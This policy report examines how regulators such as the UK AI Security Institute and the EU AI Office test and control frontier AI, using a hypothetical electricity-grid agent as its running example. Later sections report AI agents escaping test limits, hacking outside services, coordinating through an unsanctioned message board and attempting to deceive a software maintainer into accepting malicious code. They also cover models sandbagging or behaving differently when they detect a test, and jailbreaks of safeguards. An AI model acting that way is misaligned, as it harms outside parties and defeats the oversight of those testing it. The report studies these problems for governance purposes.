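# Institutional capacity for governing AI: expert regulators and deployment controls in high-risk domains

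## What does a government need in order to govern AI?

AI governance means steering how people build and use artificial intelligence through statutes, regulators, public funding, technical standards and voluntary guidance. Governments combine these in different ways. The European Union has a general statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI and relies on executive policy, existing agencies and the states (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). That paper, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, compares the written laws and policies of eight jurisdictions and states that this does not measure how well governments enforce them.

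Enforcement depends on institutional capacity, a public body's practical ability to do its job, which political scientists have long distinguished from its formal authority. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that digital systems have widened the gap between the two: a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it has complied. The difficulty is greatest with deployment controls, the rules that set whether, where, by whom or with what permissions an organisation may use an AI system. Whoever decides where such a rule should apply needs to understand both the system and the place where it will run.

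### A grid operator and its AI agent

Suppose a company runs a regional electricity grid. Its control room opens and closes circuits all day, to take lines out for maintenance or to route power around a fault. The company would like to give some of this work to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and taking actions with little human involvement. The agent would run on a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task and that firms can build into many products. (The most capable of these are called frontier models.)

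Most of the agent's mistakes would do little harm. If it opens the wrong circuit in a quiet suburb, some households lose power until an engineer closes the circuit again. But opening a circuit also pushes its load onto neighbouring lines, and on a hot afternoon, when the network is near its limits, those lines may trip in turn until a whole region loses power. Closing a circuit while a repair crew is working on it can kill the crew. Those deaths would be an irreversible failure, meaning one whose main harm nobody can repair or compensate for afterwards.

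The companies involved are among those who could refuse to go ahead with an AI system. Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, quotes the AI Act's definitions of its two main roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. In the simple case, an AI company provides the model, a software firm provides the agent and the grid operator deploys it. If the operator builds the agent in-house on a rented model, it would seem to be both provider and deployer. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, has asked for confirmation of this, because holding both roles brings more duties. Any of these firms may decline, but their reasons will be commercial as well as prudential, and the public has no say in them.

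Public testing institutes run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. Examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISSI, known until autumn 2026 as CAISI). Such an institute might know a good deal about how often the underlying model ignores an instruction when it can use tools. But it has no legal power of its own to stop the grid operator and no particular reason to know about substations.

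A supervisor of general-purpose models has legal powers over the models themselves. In the EU, the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's provisions on these models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must evaluate it and assess the risks. These duties apply however the model is later used.

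Sector regulators oversee fields such as medicines, aviation or energy, and most are much older than current AI technology. They know their sectors' risks; an energy regulator, for example, knows what a tripped power line does to a hospital. Some run licensing systems, which bar an activity until a public authority permits it. Whether an energy regulator can veto control-room software depends on national law and the terms of the operator's licence. However, sector regulators often have no staff who know how AI agents fail.

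These bodies apply rules both to models and to their uses. Rules on a model apply wherever it is used, which suits dangers that are present in any setting, such as help with building a weapon. Rules on a use apply where someone deploys the system. The grid agent needs both, because a model that is harmless in a call centre might be lethal in a control room, and a flaw in the model will appear in every product built on it.

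The EU relies mainly on national authorities to enforce its rules on how AI is used. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, either the provider or a notified body, depending on the product, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the legal requirements. A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has authorised. Once the system is on sale, Marcelin writes, a market surveillance authority can demand documents, evaluate the system and impose fines. In the grid case, that authority would typically get involved only after the agent had started switching.

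It would also have to decide whether the agent counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page puts AI safety components in electricity supply in the high-risk class because their failure could endanger lives. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's reading of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls this a "narrow gateway" because the provider must intend the system as a safety component and further conditions apply. Eurelectric lobbied for a narrow definition that would exclude "supportive or peripheral algorithms". An agent sold to prevent overloads is plausibly high-risk, while one sold to reduce losses on the lines arguably isn't, even if it sends the same commands to the same switches. An official who has only the sales brochure will sometimes misclassify the agent.

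### The five parts of capacity

The AI Act's provision on national authorities, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, is the nearest thing to a statutory checklist. Member states must give these authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. Staff must be permanently available and have an "in-depth understanding" of AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The authorities must act independently, and states must review the authorities' needs every year. Together with the powers and access to information that other parts of the law provide, these requirements cover five parts of capacity: skilled staff, access to information, legal powers, money and independence.

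Without skilled staff, the energy regulator cannot tell whether a system's tests covered the rare network conditions in which a switching error spreads, so it approves on trust or refuses out of nervousness. Hiring one expert will not fix this, because someone who understands AI agents has to work with someone who understands protection relays. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025), which deals with supervised trials of new systems, describes a "very steep learning curve" for authorities that must combine technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise on a single case.

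Skilled staff need access to the agent's logs, its test failures and preferably the agent itself. Without that access, they have to guess from published material. A body with access but no legal powers may discover that the agent is unsafe but be able only to report its concerns, which is roughly the position of a testing institute. Money matters most after the launch. If a regulator can afford only one review, it will approve one version of the agent, the provider will update the model some months later, and the approval will then apply to a version no longer in use.

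An independent regulator keeps its distance from both the company it oversees and ministers who want the project to open on time. A loss of independence is hard to spot because the regulator still holds meetings and issues decisions. Regulatory capture is the usual name for a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees.

Engin and colleagues instead divide the subject into six abilities: to use, understand, inspect, contest, enforce and adapt. The five parts are what a body needs in order to do these things. By either list, the EU is not yet fully prepared. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and contact points, but according to Marcelin, the Commission's public list showed contact points for only eight of the 27 in March 2026. The other 19 may have working offices, but their absence from the list does not suggest that they are ready.

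### When supervisors could not keep up with the models

Bank supervision before the 2008 financial crisis shows all five parts under strain. Basel II, a 2004 international accord on how much capital banks must hold against losses, let the more advanced banks calculate part of their requirement with their own risk models. These models estimated how likely borrowers were to default and how much the bank would then lose. The banks built and documented these complicated models, and a national supervisor had to decide whether the public could rely on them before approving their use.

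Engin and colleagues cite the episode as one in which regulators "systematically lacked the technical capacity" to assess the models. The record of one British bank, HBOS, is less clear-cut. According to *The failure of HBOS plc*, a report by the FCA and PRA, two successors of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the bank had 70 models in its programme and wanted 40 of them in use by 1 January 2008, covering about £402 billion of credit exposures. The FSA had too few people to examine them all, so it concentrated on the largest portfolios and extrapolated to models built on similar data or principles.

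The FSA's specialists did find flaws, and in 2006 they told the bank that its commercial property model fell short of the standard. In June 2007 an FSA committee overruled the team presenting the case and declined to approve the application at that stage. It stood by that decision when Lord Stevenson, the bank's chairman, protested to the FSA's chairman. The FSA approved the application in September, with conditions. At the end of the year, supervisors had still not properly checked whether the bank had met those conditions. They wrote to the bank that they were relying on its "own assurance" and an initial high-level look at the documents, and they planned a full review for 2008. The corporate lending models turned out to have significantly underestimated risk.

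The problem at HBOS also occurred at other banks. *The limits of model-based regulation*, by Behn, Haselmann and Vig, used German loan data to show that banks' internal estimates under Basel II were systematically 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates.

Better modellers at the FSA might not have saved HBOS. The reviews assessed whether the bank could build and validate a model from historical data. Reviewers did not open individual loan files, so even a flawless review would have revealed little about the state of the loans. The FCA and PRA add that the standard formula, the alternative to the bank's own models, might not have produced a higher capital requirement overall.

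The other parts of capacity were weak too. The Financial Services Authority (FSA)'s *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) examines the regulator's own supervision of another bank, RBS, which the government rescued with £45.5 billion of equity. The FSA had too few supervisors and specialists on the major banks. It had no formal power of approval over the contested takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, which played a significant part in RBS's collapse. It also faced political demands for a "light touch". In June 2005 its chairman wrote to the prime minister, Tony Blair, to reassure him that the FSA devoted to its largest banks only a fraction of the resources that American regulators applied to comparable ones.

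### The information gap and the speed gap

Disclosure closes part of the information gap between companies and regulators. For example, a law can require an AI agent's developer to report how often the agent issued a wrong command in testing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this remedy works only if regulators can understand the system once they have the facts. The paper uses the sociologists Collins and Evans's distinction between interactional expertise, which lets an official talk credibly with developers, and contributory expertise, which lets a person do the developers' work. AI governance today relies on interactional expertise, which the paper argues fails as systems become more opaque, particularly if a system can game the evaluations that make up its track record.

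This argument is theoretical, and it probably applies more strongly to a frontier model as a whole than to one agent in one control room, where an engineer can at least compare every command with the state of the network. But it explains why a regulator with extensive records may still not understand the system it oversees.

Regulators can get the missing expertise from industry, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that the knowledge firms offer comes mixed with their own interests, which can bias decisions even when nobody lies. In the grid case, the agent's sellers are the people best able to explain its failures. Public bodies that would prefer to employ their own experts struggle to find them. In a survey of 57 regulators reported in the OECD's *Regulating for the future*, more than half had difficulty hiring well-qualified staff, especially in digital fields.

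AI is changing faster than the rules that govern it. Prabhakar and colleagues cite a more than 280-fold fall in the cost of querying a model at a fixed level of performance between late 2022 and late 2024. The AI Act's high-risk provisions, including those for critical infrastructure, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*. A grid operator that installed an AI agent in autumn 2026 could run it for a year before those provisions applied.

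Speed also matters when overseeing AI systems in operation. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that an agent can complete several steps and change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. An inspector who visits once a year can therefore review these actions only after they have taken effect.

Legislating earlier means writing rules before anyone knows the technology's effects. People accept rules more readily while a technology is young, but by the time its effects are known, the rules meet more resistance. The OECD describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". Xavier (2026) discusses it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* and proposes that institutions sort uses partly by whether an error is reversible and fix "if-then" triggers in advance. On the grid, a trigger might take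 away the agent's switching rights after a set number of unexplained commands, without a new law or a meeting. Xavier has not tested the scheme, and someone would still have to set the threshold.

### Why controls and expertise need each other

The energy regulator has options between approving the agent and refusing it. It could let the agent recommend switching operations while a human carries them out, or let it switch only a list of minor circuits. It could also require a person to confirm each command, or require an interlock, a separate piece of conventional equipment that blocks any attempt to close a circuit on which a crew has registered work.

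To choose among these, the regulator must know which errors on this network are irreversible and how likely the agent is to make them. It must also judge whether a tired engineer will read the two-hundredth confirmation request of a night shift. Engin and colleagues warn about this kind of oversight, where a person formally reviews the machine's proposals but lacks the capacity or authority to contest them. A regulator that cannot make these judgments can only issue a blanket ban or a blanket permit.

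A well-placed control also reduces what the regulator has to understand. Without the interlock, the regulator would need to know whether the model will ever close the wrong circuit, which no amount of testing can currently establish with certainty. With the interlock in place, the regulator can address that particular hazard by checking that the interlock works, which electrical engineers know how to test. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a related observation by Maureen Ohlhausen, a former US trade commissioner, that the more prescriptive the rule and the more complex the industry, the more detailed the knowledge a regulator must collect. The energy regulator would need to know far more to write a rule about how to train the agent than to write one about which circuits the agent may operate.

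Banking regulators did something similar after the crisis. Basel III, the next accord, kept the risk models but added a leverage ratio, which requires a bank to hold capital of at least 3% of its exposures, however low its models estimate the risk to be. The Financial Services Authority described this as a simple backstop against deficiencies in the models. Such limits are crude and will sometimes block a use that would have been safe. They also still require experts. Circuits with a crew on them are easy to list, but the combinations of circuits whose loss would black out a region change with the weather and the time of day, and somebody at the regulator has to know that before agreeing to the list.

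## What must a regulator be able to find out about an AI system?

An energy regulator that wants to confine a grid agent to a safe list of circuits has to understand the agent as well as the network. It needs to find out what the agent can do, how it tends to behave when its instructions don't specify what to do, how reliable its safeguards are, what it does in daily operation and how carefully the company behind it works. A good finding on one of these does not rule out a bad finding on another. For example, an agent might be able to black out a region but never try to, or it might behave faultlessly for a year and then obey an intruder who has broken into the control room's network.

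| What to find out | Main evidence | Access needed | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Hard tasks, with human results for comparison | A version without safeguards, preferably before release | Test building, plus knowledge of the field (hacking, virology) |
| Behavioural tendencies | Long runs in realistic settings that leave room for misconduct | Full logs of every run; weights, to look for causes | Experimental design and close reading of logs |
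| Strength of safeguards | Deliberate attempts to get past them | The public interface, plus details of the filters | Adversarial testing |
| Behaviour in real use | Operating records, incident reports, complaints | Logs from both provider and deployer | Data analysis, plus engineering knowledge of the sector |
| The company's safety practice | Test plans, rules for internal use, interviews with staff | Internal documents and systems | Auditing and security engineering |

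Any customer can use the public interface, but it is a poor place to measure dangerous skills, because a model that refuses a task can look the same as one that is unable to do it. Testers therefore ask the provider for a version without its safeguards. With access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, specialists can retrain the model or study its internal workings. Logs record what a system did, and internal documents cover what testing the model cannot show, such as who may run an unreleased version. AISI gets its access under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, according to Shepparton News, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access by law.

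### How testers measure capability

A regulator can learn something about a model's capability without access to the model, from the amount of computation used to train it. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that this measure is appealing because big training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which governments can track, and because for some years more computation reliably produced a more capable model. That link weakened when developers began to get better results by letting models "reason" for longer before answering. The training figure may still help a regulator decide which models to test, but it can't replace testing.

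An evaluation starts from a question narrow enough to answer. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines how long a hacking task a model can finish without help. Testers first assemble a set of tasks. In AISI's, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system, and each task is paired with the time a human expert would need. AISI timed experts as they worked through more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

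Next the testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it issue commands, see the results and try again. They set a limit, in this case 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). They run the model on each task repeatedly, because it can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and check whether it reached the goal. They should also read the logs of failed runs, in case the set-up was at fault. Finally they use the relation between success and task length to estimate the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, that length was 16 minutes of expert work.

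Such a result is a lower bound on ability, because a model that fails to break into the target may still be capable of it. The scaffold may have been poorly designed or the budget too small, and a more patient user might succeed with the same model. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and weak elicitation is a common reason for scores that are too low.

The error can be large. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study by the AI Security Institute (AISI) with the testing company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per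 doubling. A regulator whose rule takes effect at 20% would reach opposite decisions on the same model depending on the budget used. The longer runs cost only about $10 each on average, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and repeats. AISI doesn't know whether the pattern holds outside hacking.

AISI capped its tests at 2.5 million tokens so that results could be compared across models, though it knew the cap understated what the models could do. This is sensible for tracking a trend, but anyone setting a safety limit needs to know the most a model can do, which requires a different and more expensive test.

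Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. If the questions have leaked into its training data, the model may be repeating answers. Government testers therefore keep their questions private. AISI has its own biology and chemistry sets, and *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a platform from the US standards agency that grades models on exclusive data. A test may also be easier than real conditions, so passing it doesn't show that the model could do the same to a working power company.

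### What public testers have found

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the UK Parliament on 7 September 2026, the minister for AI reported the best-known result (Narayan, 2026). The AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that the length of hacking tasks the best models could finish reliably had doubled every five months since late 2024. AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Task length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow almost sixfold at the second. Results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

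The estimate is based on few models, although it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. The small number of long tasks is a bigger weakness, since only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the token cap, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Both models performed well above the trend, but the test had become too easy to measure how far above.

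AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must take over in many steps. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, about as long as models had been taking to double their reach, and the range failed to stop the first models AISI tried after GPT-5.6 Sol.

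AISI obtained that result after switching off the model's cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI had launched the model, so an authority that relied on published results would have learned of this ability after the public had the product.

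Older evidence from other fields supports the same conclusion. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an expert baseline of 38% on its private biology questions. A model first beat that baseline in 2024, and later models have far exceeded it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed more than 40% of software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

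### Tendencies, and models that recognise a test

A test of tendencies gives a model room to misbehave and counts how often it does, whereas a capability test pushes it to succeed. For the grid agent, a tester might set a target that the agent could reach faster by ignoring a work order, then run the scenario hundreds of times with small changes in wording. The tester needs the log of every step, because an agent can bring the network to a permitted final state by a forbidden route. It is hard to write a scenario that gives the agent a reason to break a rule without in effect telling it to, and a few hundred clean runs prove little about a failure that occurs once in a million runs.

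The bigger problem is that a model may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it would in use, a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety. If it underperforms on a capability test as a result, the score is still a lower bound on its ability, but a less useful one.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Narayan told Parliament that in some of the 2026 incidents, operators had told models they were in a simulation, and the models kept acting as if they were after reaching the real internet. Testers therefore have to make a scenario realistic enough to be informative, and seal it off well enough that the model does no damage if it treats real people as part of the exercise. The most useful check on a tendencies test is probably to compare its logs with those from ordinary use.

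### How well safeguards hold

Safeguards include a model's training to refuse harmful requests, filters that block certain inputs or outputs, and limits on what an agent may access. Testers measure these safeguards by attacking them. A "universal jailbreak" is a general way round a model's safety rules, and CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the time AISI's attackers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. They got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they took is an upper bound on the strength of the safeguards, because a better attacker might be faster.

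Attackers have more ways to target agents, because agents read documents and web pages that outsiders can alter. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an answer to a parliamentary question, Narayan (2026) said that AISI's large study of attacks on agents had identified tens of thousands of vulnerabilities in sectors including finance, healthcare and customer support. That total mostly reflects how hard people looked, so it would be more useful for the energy regulator to know how many of the vulnerabilities let an outsider issue a switching command.

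Refusals can also be poorly matched to risk. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the US testing centre CAISSI. The questions are ambiguous because the same process might make a useful material or a harmful one. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and refusals did not rise with the risk or fall with the benefit. The models were right only about half the time, but a regulator shouldn't count on errors as a safeguard.

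All of this applies to models that stay on the provider's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. A strong safeguard on a closed model may therefore protect the public for about half a year before an open model has the same ability.

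### Real use, and versions nobody tested

Once the grid agent is running, the best evidence is the record of the commands it issued, the commands engineers overrode, and the near misses. The provider may hold part of this record and the grid operator the rest. To interpret it, the regulator needs a data analyst and someone who has worked in a control room, because an odd sequence of commands may be a fault in the agent or a normal response to a storm.

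The record also has to show which version was running. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, under the same name, did better in the AI Security Institute's tests than the version the institute had tested before release. It completed one cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. A provider can also change an agent without changing the model, by giving it a new tool or letting it run longer. A regulator that approved the earlier version needs to be told about such changes and needs a rule for deciding which ones require a new test.

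### What happens inside the company

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which AISI described an accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models. AISI wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Tests of the released product don't cover this internal use, and its effects may reach the public only through the next model or an accident.

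To judge whether a company is handling an unreleased model safely, a regulator would have to know who may run the model, what systems it can reach, who monitors it and what they did the last time something went wrong. The regulator would need to read internal documents, interview staff and then check whether the computer systems match the documents. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches through its collaborations with them. Most public bodies have less access, but AISI's depends on the companies' goodwill. Even a company that follows all its procedures may not be safe. AISI warned in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

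### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a committee's letter to the minister, adds that the agents had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. An agent also got into four other public services during the same test (Jungco, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken out of their constraints during hacking tests (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*).

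The AI Security Institute (AISI), a public tester, ran a hacking challenge under what its *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone came to harm.

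AISI had every log but took days to notice the activity, which lasted from 25 to 28 July, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. It had no system designed to watch the evaluation live, and general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic on the 28th. AISI then opened an investigation within an hour and published on 4 August, Cyber Daily reports. The Commons committee wrote to the minister on 4 September to ask about the OpenAI incident, which it described as "widely reported", and the minister's statement followed three days later. Outsiders depended on the companies to disclose what happened in the companies' own tests.

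People disagree about what went wrong. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She mainly blames the people who gave the agents tools and access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers repeatedly took useful routes that nobody had authorised. There is some evidence for both views. Pinsent Masons notes that AISI misconfigured some of the prompts and did not explicitly tell the agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet. But some agents exceeded their instructions even where they could have finished the task as intended. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, GPT-5.6 Sol took two, and the other five models took none. This suggests that the model mattered as well as the set-up, unless AISI ran Mythos 5 far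 more often than the others.

A regulator could have seen almost nothing from the public interface, because the behaviour arose in test and development environments, in some cases with safeguards reduced. Published capability results would have shown that such agents were able to attack real systems, but not that they would do so. The test plans would have revealed far more. An inspector who asked AISI in June whether the agents could reach the internet and who was monitoring them would have found both weaknesses without knowing any machine learning. The minister's statement that established security practice together with comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents supports this. With a live feed of the logs, a regulator might have cut three days to hours, provided someone on duty could read it.

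The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Any public body that wants to test dangerous capabilities itself will have to pay for similar precautions.

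### What every official needs, and what a few must master

Most officials who deal with AI will never run an evaluation, but they do have to read the results. An official at the energy regulator might see the headline that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a hardened network in about five hours for $50. A literate official would ask which version AISI tested, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts it made, whether anyone was defending the network and how closely the network resembled a grid operator's. The official would learn that five hours was the fastest run, not the typical one, and that the result has little bearing on how the operator's own agent will behave, though it does bear on who might attack the operator. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, outsiders could have similar abilities without safeguards by the middle of 2027, so the regulator should ask about the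 operator's defences now.

This kind of literacy takes some statistics, a rough idea of how models and agents work, and the habit of asking what a test left out. An official could probably acquire it in weeks. The specialist skills take years: building a scaffold that draws out a model's full ability, attacking safeguards, telling a broken test from a real failure, and containing an agent that can hack. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, reports that AISI has over a hundred technical experts. His historical comparison is Britain's factory inspectorate, which began in 1833 with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Earlier laws had achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Problems with an AI agent may be harder to see than a child working at a machine, because they may not show in a polished test report.

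Contractors can supply part of the specialist work. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that his company could build tests in any domain the government cares about, but that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions. AI-literate officials can do much of that, as long as the test report contains what they need. The AI Security Institute notes that some organisations still don't disclose the token limits they used. An official who knows to look for the limit can send such a report back, but would need a specialist to rerun the test with a higher limit and see whether the score goes up.

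## Who checks advanced AI today, and with what staff, money and powers?

An energy regulator that has a doubtful test report and no specialist to rerun the test can get help from few places. Three bodies hold much of the public-sector expertise on frontier models: the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Office in Brussels. Other countries also have institutes. In May 2026, for example, AISI announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart.

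CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets around $80 million. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, but only about 40 in its AI safety unit. Most of those 40 had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the unit had perhaps 20 to 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at AISI.

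| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical experts (2026) | "Tiny", according to ABC News (November 2026) | More than 140, with more than 40 in the safety unit (June 2026) |
| Annual budget | About $80 million (November 2026) | $10 million (November 2026) | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Legal power over developers | None; access is voluntary | None of its own; access is voluntary | Can demand information and access, order a recall and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) |
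| Place in government | Inside the science ministry | Inside the Commerce Department, with an informal line to the White House (November 2026) | Inside the European Commission |
| Publication | Publishes test results | Stopped publishing its evaluations in June 2026 | Did not name the developers it questioned about safety in August 2026 |

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office has by far the strongest legal powers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a series of increasingly intrusive steps. Suppose the provider of the model inside the grid agent reports that the model almost never ignores an instruction when it can use tools, but the AI Office doubts this.

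Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand the provider's technical documentation, its reports on the model and a summary of the training data. A provider that ignores the demand, or sends incomplete or misleading documents, can be fined.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or after a "qualified alert" about systemic risk from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The office may appoint panel members to do the testing. The provider must give them access through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. In the grid case, someone outside the company would run the model hundreds of times at this stage and count the instructions it ignored.

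If the office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets it require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce the risk. In the most extreme case, the office can make the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A recall could work for a model that runs on the provider's own computers, but nobody can recall published weights from people who have already downloaded them.

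Before it requests access or orders measures, the office may open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases. This may avoid years of litigation, but officials have to judge whether the promised fix would work, which takes nearly as much expertise as finding the fault.

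Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. The Commission imposes these fines itself. The EU's privacy law, by contrast, relies on 27 national data protection authorities, some of them short of resources, which has slowed enforcement.

### The first requests

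The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, found the document more complex than its heading, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

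The European Commission has asked AI developers about their safety practices. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people, or AI, from stealing their models, how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen would not say which companies had received the questions, only that some had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law.

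A company that does not reply receives a second request and faces a fine if it ignores that one too. These questions are useful, but they all rely on a company's own account of itself. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about this weakness. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, for example about how much computation a company used or how a model performed in an evaluation.

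According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The office might learn more about a careless test from a whistleblower than from a long reply drafted by lawyers, and at much lower cost, but it can't plan its supervision around people who may never come forward.

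### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The AI Office's first hard case came from incidents over the summer, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 October, the Commission had asked both companies for information about the incidents, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

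The follow-up questions were more specific than those in August. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

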